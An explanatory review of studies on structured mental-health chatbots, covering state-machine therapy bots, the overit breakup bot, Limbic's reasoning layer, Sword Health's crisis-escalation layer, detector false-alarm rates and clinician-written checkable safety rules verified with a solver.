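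Labelling the user's feelings is a riskier decision than it looks. A language model must choose positive or negative, and if it chooses positive, the chatbot skips the questions about what has happened. The model has no label for an ambiguous answer such as "fine, I suppose". The two-message minimum helps a little because the user has to say more than that before the model chooses, but a guarded person may still reveal little.

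Elahimanesh and colleagues randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three GPT-4o chatbots for eight days. The first had the state machine. The second had the same prompts and knowledge of the technique, but in one long block of instructions. The third had neither and worked as a general companion. Afterwards, participants rated their chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | State machine | Same prompts in one block | Plain GPT-4o |
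|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 3.96 | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Trust | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Empathy | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.90 |
| Satisfaction | 3.64 | 3.35 | 3.47 |
| Memory of earlier conversations | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.26 |
| Off-topic replies (lower is better) | 1.73 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

Only the difference in naturalness was statistically significant (p = 0.0018). With this many ratings, one might differ by chance, but this result would remain significant after correcting for the number of ratings. It is a little surprising, since one might expect following a flowchart to make a chatbot feel more mechanical.

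The chat logs suggest a simple explanation, which is that the state machine wrote shorter messages. They averaged 230 characters, compared with 409 for the single block of instructions and 635 for plain GPT-4o. A model told only to ask about today's feelings writes a short question, whereas a model with the whole therapy in its prompt tends to explain at length. If length is what people noticed, a developer might get much of the benefit by telling an ordinary chatbot to keep its messages short, but the trial didn't include a chatbot like that.

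The state machine also kept a memory of earlier conversations, which it updated every three messages, and chose exercises to suit the user, while the second chatbot followed a fixed schedule. Elahimanesh and colleagues claim in their conclusion to have isolated the effect of structure, but they correctly acknowledge in their limitations that they can't separate it from the effect of memory.

With about 22 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only large differences in trust, empathy or satisfaction, so it could have missed a modest gain in trust. Plain GPT-4o had the highest average score for empathy, though that may also be due to chance.

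We also don't know how much of the therapy people received. The state machine sent each participant about 21 messages over the eight days. A complete pass through its states takes around ten, so that would be enough for only about two passes, although the programme had exercises for every day. Elahimanesh and colleagues don't report how often users reached an exercise or how often the judge moved them on at the wrong time, so we can't tell whether the machine kept to its protocol. They didn't measure safety or clinical outcomes, and none of the 12 states is for a crisis.

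### overit

A chatbot for people getting over a breakup relies more on counting. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) describes overit, which holds a single conversation of about 20 minutes. It asks what happened, looks for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", helps the user consider other explanations, and ends by asking what has changed in their thinking.

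Menzel and colleagues cite two reasons for not putting all this into one prompt. Models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. Training also inclines them to agree with people, so a model told to both comfort users and challenge their beliefs in the same prompt tends only to comfort them. That would defeat the purpose, because the method depends on questioning what the user believes about the breakup.

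overit therefore shows the model instructions for the current phase only, together with general guidance, the conversation so far and the user's answers to a questionnaire. On every turn, a second call to the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the last three exchanges and checks five milestones, such as whether the user has named a painful belief and whether the chatbot has challenged it. But the phases change mainly according to the number of turns, and only one milestone can hold the conversation back. In simplified form:

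```python
if turn >= LAST_TURN[phase]:                  # ordinary counting
    if phase != 2 or belief_identified:       # a language model's judgement
        phase = phase + 1
```

The design follows Wasenmüller's but leaves far fewer transitions to a model. If every other change depends only on the turn count, the main way the sequence can fail is through a wrong judgement about the painful belief. But the turn count doesn't show whether the user is ready. Someone who needs ten messages to describe the breakup may have to move on after six, and the whole conversation can last at most 18 turns.

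The trial enrolled 254 adults in the United States and Britain and compared overit with a control group that only filled in the questionnaires. After seven days, scores on a 16-item scale of breakup distress had fallen by 9.2 points among people who used overit and by 3.7 points in the control group. The difference is about 0.70 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for one conversation. By about five weeks it had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations, mostly because the control group kept improving. overit may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, which people in distress would still welcome.

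A third of the participants didn't complete the seven-day questionnaire. If people who disliked the conversation were more likely to drop out, the real benefit is smaller than the one measured. Only the chatbot group saw their distress scores in the app. The breakups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average, so the trial provides little evidence about the first few weeks after one.

The control group, which used no chatbot, is also as weak a comparison as the waiting list in Tessa's trial. Any sympathetic conversation about the breakup might have helped as much as the four phases did, and Menzel and colleagues say a future trial should compare overit with a chatbot that offers support without the structure. The Self-Attachment trial made that kind of comparison but measured only people's impressions. A trial that also measured distress, as the overit trial did, would show whether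 the structure itself helps people feel better.

People's impressions of an app are a poor substitute for that. The overit researchers also asked everyone to rate the app's empathy and support. People who had used the chatbot rated the app 6.26 on average, but those who had only filled in a survey still rated it 4.78.

### Limbic's reasoning layer

In March 2026, Limbic, a British company that supplies software to health services, published a much larger study in *Nature Medicine* of a system that adds clinical reasoning to a language model. The company calls this addition the Limbic Layer, or a "cognitive layer".

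Public descriptions of how the layer works are brief. An earlier preprint, *The Limbic Layer*, calls it "a novel system of machine learning (ML) models" that gives a language model specialised clinical decision-making. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, add that the layer does the most during structured therapy sessions and little during open conversation. They report that it improved GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 equally. Since these models come from four companies, the layer probably works outside the model, as a runtime constraint.

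The details of Limbic's reasoning layer are proprietary. Limbic's summary of the study and the preprint's abstract don't explain what the layer's models predict, what data Limbic trained them on, or whether the layer can block a reply or only influences what the language model writes. Anyone can read Wasenmüller's script and see that it has no rule for a patient who refuses an exercise, but an outsider would have to test Limbic's layer or ask the company to find out whether it has a similar gap.

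In the controlled part of the study, 227 people had a live, unscripted session with a language model alone, the same model with Limbic's layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Then 22 clinicians, who didn't know which was which, rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, the standard measure of how skilfully someone delivers CBT. AI sessions with the layer scored 43% higher on average than those without it, and the clinicians preferred them 83% of the time. Sessions with the layer also scored higher than the human therapists' sessions on every aspect of competence the clinicians assessed. The participants rated the AI and the human therapists about the same.

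This is good evidence that the layer changes what a language model writes in a CBT session, and that clinicians like the change. The study used both random assignment and blind rating, which few studies in this field do. It is less clear how much of the gain a simpler method could achieve, because the study compared the layer with models that lacked it. A public script like Wasenmüller's, running on the same models, would have been a harder test.

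The 43% increase is also hard to interpret without the underlying scores. The scale normally goes up to 66 points, with 40 as the usual threshold for competence. A rise from 25 to 36 and a rise from 35 to 50 are both increases of about 43%, but only the second reaches that threshold.

### Objections to the Limbic study

Critics' first objection is that Limbic's own team led the research. Therapist Brief, a newsletter for therapists, says this doesn't disqualify the study but calls for independent researchers to repeat it. They would need access to the layer, so the commercial choice to keep its workings secret is also a scientific problem.

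The comparison with human therapists is weaker than the comparison between models. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), an unsigned article, reports that each participant had one text session and that only six therapists took part. If that is right, the human score depends heavily on who those six were and how well they type. Therapists normally rely on tone of voice and facial expression, and a single session gives them no chance to build on earlier ones. A language model can produce a long, well-organised reply within seconds. The result may therefore reflect the text format as much as the therapists' ability. Blinding may also have been imperfect, since clinicians who read many transcripts can learn to recognise a chatbot's style.

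The most important objection is that the clinicians rated technique, not whether patients recovered. Therapist Brief points out that the study doesn't compare patients' outcomes with those of standard therapy, and that it leaves open questions about side effects and dropout rates. The AI outperformed therapists on ratings of transcripts, so the headline of the company's press release, Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, is easy to misread as a claim about recovery.

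Limbic does not appear to have replied directly to these critics, but the second part of its study addresses recovery. Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 people who used the company's app in North America or alongside treatment in England's NHS Talking Therapies service. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of those with the most exposure to the reasoning layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less.

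The gap of 19 percentage points is large, but the layer may not have caused it, because nobody assigned people to more or less exposure. The layer is most active in structured sessions, so the people with the most exposure had done the most structured therapy. Someone who completes CBT exercises in an app is probably more motivated, and perhaps less ill, than someone who opens it occasionally, and would be more likely to recover with any program. The NHS patients were also seeing human therapists. Limbic could test whether the layer caused the gap by switching it on for a random half of its users and comparing recovery rates.

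An earlier study of the company's app shares the weakness of being observational. Habicht (2025) followed NHS patients who used the app alongside human-led therapy. According to Medical Device Network, the study included 244 patients, and those with the app attended 42% more sessions and had a 25% higher recovery rate than those who had only the usual exercises and workbooks. The study supports using such an app between appointments more than it supports replacing the therapist with a chatbot.

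### Skilled sessions and patients who recover

A study from outside the company offers a less favorable view of what structure can do. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University in Denmark and colleagues, tested a CBT chatbot on 65 students with mild to moderate distress, each of whom had one 30-minute session. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that a second model tracked the time and the conversation and signaled when the chatbot should move to the next phase.

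The chatbot reached the 40-point threshold for competence in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists across 18 earlier studies. The human scores in the six best of those studies did not differ significantly from the chatbot's. The chatbot was better than the humans at showing empathy but worse at CBT's specific techniques, such as identifying a patient's key beliefs and fitting an exercise to the person.

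This pattern makes sense for a system that controls only the phases. The second model can signal when it is time for an exercise, but the chatbot still has to choose a suitable one and use it well. Limbic reports that its layer improves these techniques too, which would be an advance on a script if independent researchers confirmed it.

The two studies shouldn't be compared too closely. The Danish chatbot ran on a local computer, and its model may have been weaker than the ones Limbic used. Its raters were graduate students who knew they were rating an AI, and the human scores came from earlier studies, where many patients may have had more serious problems. The scale was also designed for recordings, so raters who see only text may misjudge some of the skills it covers, which is a problem for Limbic's ratings too.

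Fidelity is how closely a treatment follows its method. Herbener warns that skill observed by raters is not the same as clinical effectiveness, which probably also depends on patients' expectations and their relationship with the therapist. In *AI Agents Are Coming*, Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) argue that even an AI system that could deliver a whole course of therapy with high fidelity might not be as effective as treatment that involves a human. They base this on older internet programmes, which have generally worked better when a person guided the patient. They think a system should be judged by whether it gets patients to do the work of therapy, but they found no studies of AI therapy that had measured this.

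A chatbot can therefore follow every stage of a protocol without helping the patient, and patients can improve even when nobody has assessed the chatbot's technique. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in symptoms in a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot, involving 106 people with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptom improvement is what matters to patients, but a developer deciding which part of a protocol to enforce needs a trial that measures both symptoms and adherence to the protocol, because a fall in symptoms doesn't show which steps produced it.

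Another approach is to prevent the model from controlling the treatment itself. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a study of internet-based CBT for social anxiety in which participants received feedback from either a human or an AI. They expected more from human feedback, but their anxiety fell almost as much with AI feedback. Internet-based CBT usually consists of lessons and exercises that clinicians prepare in advance. In such a course, a badly judged comment from the AI could still discourage someone, but it wouldn't change the lessons that follow.

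## Sword Health's escalation layer: detecting risk and inserting a protocol

Session plans rarely cover emergencies. The Self-Attachment chatbot had no state for a crisis, so if a user had mentioned suicide during an exercise, the reply would have been whatever the model generated. In July 2026 Sword Health, a digital health company, published a safety layer that could fill this gap in many chatbots. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes how the layer checks each message for signs that users may harm themselves or someone else. If it finds any, it gives the main language model a written protocol to follow.

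### From a message to a protocol

Each user message goes through up to three steps.

1. A small classifier labels the message "safe", "self-harm" or "harm to others". It also takes in all the earlier turns, because a reply like "yeah, most days" means little without the question.
2. If the label isn't "safe", a larger model, GPT-5-chat, checks it against a written policy. Areias and colleagues call this step the pass-gate. It should clear figures of speech, academic discussion, and past events with no sign of current danger.
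3. If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the software adds an escalation protocol for that type of risk to the main model's prompt.

In outline:

```python
label = classify(message, history)                 # small model
if label != "safe" and pass_gate(label, history):  # GPT-5-chat rechecks
    prompt = prompt + PROTOCOLS[label]
reply = generate(prompt)                           # main model
```

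The developers tuned the classifier to miss as few real cases as possible and the pass-gate to remove false alarms. They tested both on two public collections of single messages. The pass-gate cut the share of safe messages wrongly flagged from 10.0% to 1.6% in the first collection, but only from 7.5% to 5.9% in the second, which consists of Reddit posts about mental health. In both, it also wrongly cleared about 1% of the messages that did carry risk. The classifier had already missed about 11% of the risky messages, and the pass-gate could not catch these because it checks only the messages the classifier flags.

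Under the self-harm protocol, the main model should respond with empathy, name the safety concern openly, suggest a crisis line if the danger seems imminent, and keep the conversation going. If the signs are ambiguous, it should ask before it escalates. The developers drew on the C-SSRS and the Stanley-Brown safety plan, but their published outline contains general principles, with no fixed questions or branches. A clinician reading the transcript could judge whether the reply was suitable, but couldn't check it against a list of required questions.

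Ordinary code can guarantee that the protocol reaches the prompt, but the protocol is still an instruction, and the main model may follow it badly. For example, it might write a long, sympathetic reply that leaves out the crisis line. The layer doesn't check the reply before the user sees it, but a developer could add a few lines of code to look for the crisis line's number whenever the protocol calls for it.

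### What the psychologists found

The evaluation used simulated patients. The researchers turned Reddit posts into 200 patient profiles, and a language model played each patient in conversations with two main models, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and the smaller open model Qwen3.5-27B. The safety layer was on in 400 conversations. Another 262 served as comparisons. Each began with the history of one of the 400, up to the point where the layer first confirmed a risk, and then continued without the layer. Five licensed psychologists from outside the company labelled the 662 conversations without knowing which had the layer, and either three or all five of them read each conversation.

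In the 400 conversations with the layer on, it detected risk with a sensitivity of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.95) and a specificity of 0.85 (0.78 to 0.91). These figures depend on the researchers' labeling rule, which counted a conversation as risky if even one psychologist flagged one message. The rule is a sensible precaution, but it counted an alarm as correct even if most psychologists saw no danger. A stricter rule would probably have lowered the specificity, though it might have raised the sensitivity by removing borderline cases.

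A conversation counted as detected even if the layer reacted to a later message than the psychologists did. For individual messages, sensitivity was only 0.57. The typical delay was zero turns, but the average was 1.9, so in some conversations the layer was several turns late. It could therefore miss a user who leaves after the first worrying message.

Areias and colleagues found no significant decline in accuracy as conversations grew longer. This is encouraging, since lapses tend to accumulate over a long exchange. But only 47 of the 400 conversations had 19 turns or more, so a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also excluded conversations of 50 turns or more.

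The main outcome was whether the chatbot's response suited the risk. The table shows the estimated share of risky conversations in each category, with 95% credible intervals for the first row.

| Psychologists' rating | Qwen, layer off | Qwen, layer on | GPT-5-chat, layer off | GPT-5-chat, layer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 28.3% (14–45) | 87.5% (66–96) | 62.9% (28–86) | 88.5% (69–97) |
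| Too weak | 63.9% | 4.3% | 31.5% | 6.2% |
| No meaningful response | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Too strong | 6.5% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 5.2% |

Both models improved, plausibly by 39 to 74 percentage points for Qwen and by 7 to 50 for GPT-5-chat. These intervals are wide partly because they allow for differences between the psychologists, and there were only five of them.

When the models responded badly without the layer, they had usually detected the danger but done too little about it. A written protocol suits that problem, which may be why the layer brought the weaker model level with the stronger one. Roughly one in eight risky conversations still got a response that the psychologists considered wrong for the situation. Areias and colleagues don't report how many of these failures came from missed risks and how many from following the protocol badly. A developer would need to know, because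 missed risks call for a better detector, while poor use of the protocol calls for a check on the reply.

The protocol did not make the chatbots noticeably colder. The estimated share of conversations in which Qwen mostly or completely preserved rapport rose from 55% to 70%. For GPT-5-chat, the share fell from about 76% to 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. The small increases in overly strong responses could also be due to chance.

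Because each pair of conversations had the same history, the comparison isolates the effect of the inserted protocol fairly well. But the models without the layer had no safety instructions, and the study didn't test the simpler option of putting the whole protocol in the prompt from the first message. That option may well be worse, since Areias and colleagues cite other research in which more than a third of replies were inappropriate even though the prompt had asked for suitable responses to suicide risk.

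Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, and the tenth has received a fee from the company. Its researchers wrote both the protocol and the rating scale, and the two favour much the same behaviour, such as offering crisis resources. The company has published the annotated conversations, so independent researchers can at least check the labels. Areias and colleagues acknowledge that real users in crisis are likely to be harder to read than simulated ones.

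### Why most alarms would be false

Of the 662 test conversations, 499 carried risk. The share would be far smaller in an ordinary service, so an alarm would be weaker evidence of risk. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 conversations carry risk and that the layer is as accurate as it was in the test.

- Of the 100 risky conversations, it detects 92 and misses 8.
- Of the 9,900 safe conversations, it wrongly flags 15%, or 1,485.
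- It therefore raises 1,577 alarms, of which 92 are real, or about 6%.

In general, if p is the share of conversations that carry risk:

share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The 1% is an illustration. If 5% of conversations carried risk, about 24% of the alarms would be real. But 1% is plausible for some services. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Clinicians read 600 of them, chosen at random, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, or 1%. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 0.4% to 2.2%. The sample also included only users who had agreed to share their data.

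Specificity matters more than sensitivity here. Raising specificity from 0.85 to 0.95 would remove 990 of the 1,485 false alarms, while raising sensitivity from 0.92 to 1.00 would find eight more people but remove no false alarms.

The false alarms in safe conversations must also have been about harm to others, because the layer's specificity for self-harm alone was 1.00 in the test. The published rates imply that roughly 250 of the 400 conversations carried no self-harm risk. Even with no false alarms in those 250, the true rate could still be just over 1%, which would mean about 120 false self-harm alarms in the example above. If the 100 risky conversations were all about self-harm, there would also be about 91 real alarms. That ratio is manageable, so a service would benefit from keeping alarms about self-harm and alarms about harm to others in separate queues.

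Combining them would create a lot of work. If a clinician needed ten minutes to review each alarm, 1,577 alarms would take about 263 hours, with 16 false alarms for every real one. Reviewers who see that many false alarms are likely to start skimming. In an audit by Ash's developers, an LLM judge labelled each conversation four times. At first, clinicians reviewed any conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the chatbot's own detector had missed. That produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so the researchers raised the threshold to three flags out of four.

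False alarms also burden users. In the example, the chatbot would suddenly ask 15% of people in safe conversations about their safety. Sword Health's protocol makes this gentler than a canned warning, and some people may not mind. Others may react like the woman who left Tessa after its crisis module misread her. The evaluation can't show which reaction is more common, because the psychologists rated the chatbot's response only in conversations where they had seen a risk. The figures for rapport and overly strong responses therefore provide little evidence about users the layer flagged by mistake.

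### How other detectors compare

Sword Health's classifier follows a method the company had published five months earlier. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained two small classifiers on simulated conversations, using the same three labels, to separate real danger from the distress people normally talk about in therapy. General-purpose filters often react to the topic, so they may treat a past suicide attempt like a current plan.

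This type of classifier calculates the probability that a message is unsafe, and the developer chooses how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more unsafe messages but also raises more false alarms. To compare detectors fairly, Farinhas and colleagues set each one to catch 90% of the unsafe messages and measured the share of safe messages it flagged. The larger MindGuard model flagged 3.1%. Llama Guard 3, a general filter from Meta, flagged 6.6%, and a much larger filter from OpenAI flagged 8.4%.

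The test messages came from 67 conversations in which psychologists played patients, and three other psychologists labelled the messages by majority vote. Only about 42 of the 1,134 messages were unsafe. Catching 90% of those means catching about 38, so a few messages could have changed the ranking.

A false-alarm rate of 3.1% per message also adds up over a conversation. The conversations averaged about 17 user messages, so if errors were independent, about 41% of safe conversations would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.969¹⁷ ≈ 0.41). The real share should be lower because errors probably cluster in conversations with dark humour or painful memories, but those are the conversations where interrupting the user is worst. This is a good reason to recheck flags with a second model, as the July system does.

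The best published figures for a mental health filter come from Verily, a health technology company. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) report a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992 on 1,800 simulated messages in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, later published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The filter is a language model with a detailed prompt. It first decides whether a message shows a crisis, then sorts it into types such as suicide, psychosis or abuse. OpenAI's general moderation model caught only 42% of the same crisis messages but hardly ever raised a false alarm.

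Verily's test was fairly easy. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, and the other half of the set covered subjects such as appointments, insurance and lab results. A filter can score well on such a set by separating explicit statements of danger from routine questions, but a therapy chatbot has to distinguish despair from danger. On 794 messages from an outside collection, sensitivity stayed high at 0.982 but specificity fell to 0.859. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a similar pattern in an open-source detector, which was almost perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples but caught about 89% of a smaller set of indirect or coded ones.

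The following table applies the same 1% to each detector. The comparison is rough because some studies counted messages and others counted whole conversations.

| Detector and test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that are real at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword Health's layer, simulated conversations | 0.92 | 0.85 | 6% |
| MindGuard (larger model), role-played messages | 0.90 | 0.969 | 23% |
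| Verily's filter, its own simulated messages | 0.990 | 0.992 | 56% |
| Verily's filter, outside messages | 0.982 | 0.859 | 7% |
| Ash's audit judge, 600 real conversations | 1.00 | 0.992 | 55% (observed) |

The two rows for Verily's filter show that its alarms go from mostly real to mostly false when the safe messages in the test are harder to classify. In a similar calculation for their own messages, Nelson and colleagues estimated that 72% of alarms would be real if 2% of messages showed a crisis. They concluded that even the best filters will raise many false alarms when crises are rare, and that people should review the alerts.

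The Ash result is the only one here from real users, which makes it the most relevant to a working service. The judge found all six conversations that clinicians had identified, and five of its 11 flags were false. But six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%. The judge also ran after the conversations had ended, not while users were waiting for a reply.

### What the software does after an alarm

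Ash has a live detector, which also uses a quick first pass followed by a slower language model. When the detector confirms a suicide risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach human support. The main model doesn't write this banner, so it can't leave the banner out. The developers also trained the main model to recognise danger and offer help by itself.

The audit shows why two independent routes are useful. Across 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the live detector had missed. In 77 of them, the main model had provided crisis resources anyway. One user had explained a private code for self-harm early in a conversation and later used only the code, which the detector missed but the main model interpreted correctly. In the other three, all involving self-injury without suicidal intent, the user got no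 crisis resources in that conversation. Most of the study's authors work for the company that makes Ash.

Sword Health's layer doesn't show the user a banner with a crisis line. If its classifier misses a message, the user depends on the main model to escalate on its own, which happened properly in an estimated 63% of risky conversations with GPT-5-chat and 28% with Qwen. Adding a banner to the inserted protocol would be simple, and the user would then see the crisis line even if the model left it out.

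SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, describes a stricter design that replaces the model's reply with a fixed message when the risk is high. If a disclosure isn't an active crisis, the system shows resources and continues the conversation. A fixed message is more predictable than an inserted instruction, but it could feel like a rejection to someone who has just admitted something difficult. With a specificity of 0.85, this design would also replace the model's reply for many people who were in no danger.

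None of these responses is a risk assessment, in which someone asks a set of questions and records the answers. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does this with three agents, all based on GPT-4o. The first, Amanda, holds an ordinary supportive conversation. A supervisor model monitors it for signs of suicide or self-harm, violence by a partner, or substance misuse. When the supervisor detects one, a third agent takes over and works through 11 questions on that subject, and the program stores the answers in a structured form. If the answers show a clear risk, the system displays contact details and ends the conversation. Otherwise Amanda takes over again.

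Research assistants role-played 40 cases based on real people's experiences. The system asked all the required questions in the suicide and self-harm cases, 95% of them in the partner violence cases and 87% in the substance misuse cases. In one conversation, it stopped asking questions when the user said she felt unsafe and tried to comfort her instead. In others, when users said they no longer drank or took drugs, the system skipped the questions about how often they had done so, without finding out how long ago they had stopped.

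This leaves the assessment incomplete, though a sympathetic listener might do the same. Vowels and colleagues recommend hard constraints that prevent the system from moving on until it has covered every required item. The simplest would be a loop in ordinary code, like the one that could guarantee that all nine PHQ-9 items are covered. The coders did not count a question as required if they thought the user had already answered it, so the 100% for suicide depends partly on their judgement.

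Unlike Sword Health's protocol, the three-agent system records each answer separately, so a program or a clinician can use the answers afterwards. For example, a rule layer could send anyone who reports a plan straight to a human. But a false alarm puts the user through 11 questions, so this design needs an accurate supervisor. Vowels and colleagues tested only cases that involved a risk, so they don't report how often the supervisor reacted to safe conversations.

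### Who receives the escalation

In Sword Health's evaluation, escalation means that the chatbot writes a suitable reply, not that another person takes over, as in a hospital. The protocol may tell the user to contact a crisis line or the emergency services, but the study didn't test whether anyone would. The three-agent system could email a researcher when it found a risk, but the team left this feature off because the cases were fictional.

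Software can speed up a handover if staff are waiting for it. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Cerebral, an American telehealth company whose patients can send chat messages. The system picks out possible crisis messages and passes them to crisis specialists. In live use it caught 98% of crisis messages, and 66% of its alarms were real. The median time before a specialist dealt with a message fell from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. The system doesn't have to send the patient anything, so a false alarm takes up some of a specialist's time but doesn't interrupt a conversation.

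The Therabot trial relied on people even more. Heinz and colleagues, who ran it at Dartmouth, reported in *NEJM AI* (2025) that trained staff read the chatbot's messages after it sent them. The staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct unsuitable replies, such as medical advice. The trial's good results therefore came from a chatbot with clinical supervision, and a company that released the same software without the staff could not assume it would be as safe.

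Those 13 corrections also show a gap in Sword Health's design. Its classifier checks the user's messages for danger, so a harmful answer to a harmless question would not trigger it. Therabot's staff could catch such answers because they read both sides of the conversation, but only after the participant had seen the reply, and they then had to contact the participant to correct it. Checking replies before they are sent could prevent some of this, provided someone has written down what the chatbot must never say.

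## Four safety rules written by clinicians and applied by program

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes four rules for chatbot replies and how a program applies them. The research team, at the University of California, Irvine, drafted the rules from published guidelines. Two team members, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, then corrected the draft and had the final say on its content.

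### From sixteen facts to a verdict

The rules apply to a single user message and the chatbot's reply to it.

- If the message signals a crisis, or the conversation is about self-harm, the reply must contain 988 or 911, the US numbers for the suicide and crisis line and the emergency services.
- If the user's condition is moderately severe or worse, the reply must suggest seeing a licensed medical or mental health professional.
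- The reply may name or explain a medication, but must not give a dose or instructions for taking it.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or approve of the behaviour. It may always acknowledge the user's feelings.

The fourth rule covers advice like Tessa's calorie deficit, provided the program recognises that the user has an eating disorder.

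To apply the rules, the program needs to know what the message and the reply contain. A language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, answers 16 factual questions, seven about the message and nine about the reply. Ordinary code then overrides one answer, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, by searching the text. The remaining steps are also ordinary code. In simplified form:

```python
crisis_signal = (crisis_indicated or acute_distress
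                 or lethal_means_mentioned or medication_quantity_question)
severity = CRISIS if crisis_signal else max(distress, impairment)

needs_crisis_number = ((severity == CRISIS or context == "self-harm")
                       and not has_988_or_911)
needs_referral      = severity >= MODERATE and not has_referral
medication_advice   = names_medication and (gives_dose or gives_instruction)
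reinforces_harm     = (context in ["self-harm", "disordered eating"]
                       and (numeric_target or approves_behaviour))
```

Suppose a user writes, "I've tried everything since I lost my job and nothing works. I'm not sleeping and I've stopped seeing my friends." The chatbot replies, "That sounds exhausting. Could you plan one small thing with a friend this week?"

The hardest of the 16 questions here is whether the message shows acute distress. The trainees' definition requires hopeless language, such as "nothing works", about the person's life or self, not a particular situation. If the model decides this user means the job search, it answers no. Suppose it also finds no other crisis signal, grades distress and impairment as moderate, and reports that the reply has no referral. Severity is then moderate, so `needs_referral` is true and the other three rules are false. The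 program keeps the reply and adds a line suggesting professional help.

If a reply lacks a required crisis number or breaks either of the last two rules, the program discards it and shows a fallback message instead. If a reply breaks several rules, a fixed order of priority determines the outcome. The program records which rules the reply broke and which facts it had to fill in because the model couldn't determine them. Lyu and colleagues used placeholders for the added line and the fallback messages, and the trainees had not yet approved any wording, so the study doesn't show how users would react to the final messages.

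### What the solver proved

Lyu and colleagues checked the rules with Z3, a solver that searches for values that would make a statement false. If it can show that no such values exist, it has proved the statement. They proved seven properties, five of them about severity:

1. Severity is "crisis" exactly when there is at least one crisis signal.
2. Severity is never lower than the grade for distress or the grade for impairment.
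3. Without a crisis signal, severity equals the higher of those two grades.
4. Two raised grades don't combine into a still higher one.
5. Without a crisis signal, severity never goes above "high".
6. The program demands a crisis number exactly when severity is "crisis" or the context is self-harm, and the reply contains neither number.
7. Disordered eating alone, without a crisis, never triggers that demand.

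They also ran the rules on every valid combination of the 16 facts. There are four yes-or-no questions about crisis signals, two questions with four grades, and the context, which must have four possible values for the published total to work out. On the reply side, two linked questions about crisis resources allow three combinations, and seven more questions have yes-or-no answers:

2⁴ × 4² × 4 × 3 × 2⁷ = 393,216

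Listing every combination confirmed that each rule can fire, that each combination leads to exactly one outcome, and that a reply passes only when it breaks no rule.

The proofs are sound but modest. Several of the seven properties nearly restate definitions in the code, and a computer could also have established all seven by quickly checking all 393,216 cases. The proofs are mainly useful for catching mistakes when someone edits the rules. For example, one trainee decided that self-injury should always call for a crisis number but that disordered eating should not. After a programmer added this, the solver could confirm within seconds that the exemption worked and that nothing else had broken.

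The proofs don't show that the facts are true. A language model supplies 15 of the 16 facts, and it can misread a message just as it can misread a typed PHQ-9 answer. The solver also doesn't check the text search, which looks only for the digits 988, so a reply that discouraged the user from calling 988 would satisfy the rule.

A solver also cannot check whether the rules are clinically right. For example, the medication rule applies only when the reply itself names the medication. If a user names one and the chatbot replies with a dose for "it", the rule may not be triggered. The solver would not flag this, because the program follows the rule as written.

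### The same rules in the hands of an LLM judge

A developer could skip the 16 questions and give the rules directly to an LLM judge. Lyu and colleagues tested this with the same Llama model and rule text on 294 exchanges from a public dataset, which included replies from five chatbots. Both trainees had labelled the severity and the applicable rules for 94 of the user messages.

The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 of the 294 exchanges (35%). They agreed 95% of the time on the medication rule but 49% on the crisis-number rule. The judge gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs with sampling turned off, so randomness doesn't explain the disagreements.

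| | Rule layer | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a crisis number that the reply already contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False crisis alarms, by the trainees' labels | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Missed crisis violations, by the trainees' labels | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Blocked replies to messages sampled as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Outcomes that varied over three runs with random sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
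| Average time per exchange | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |

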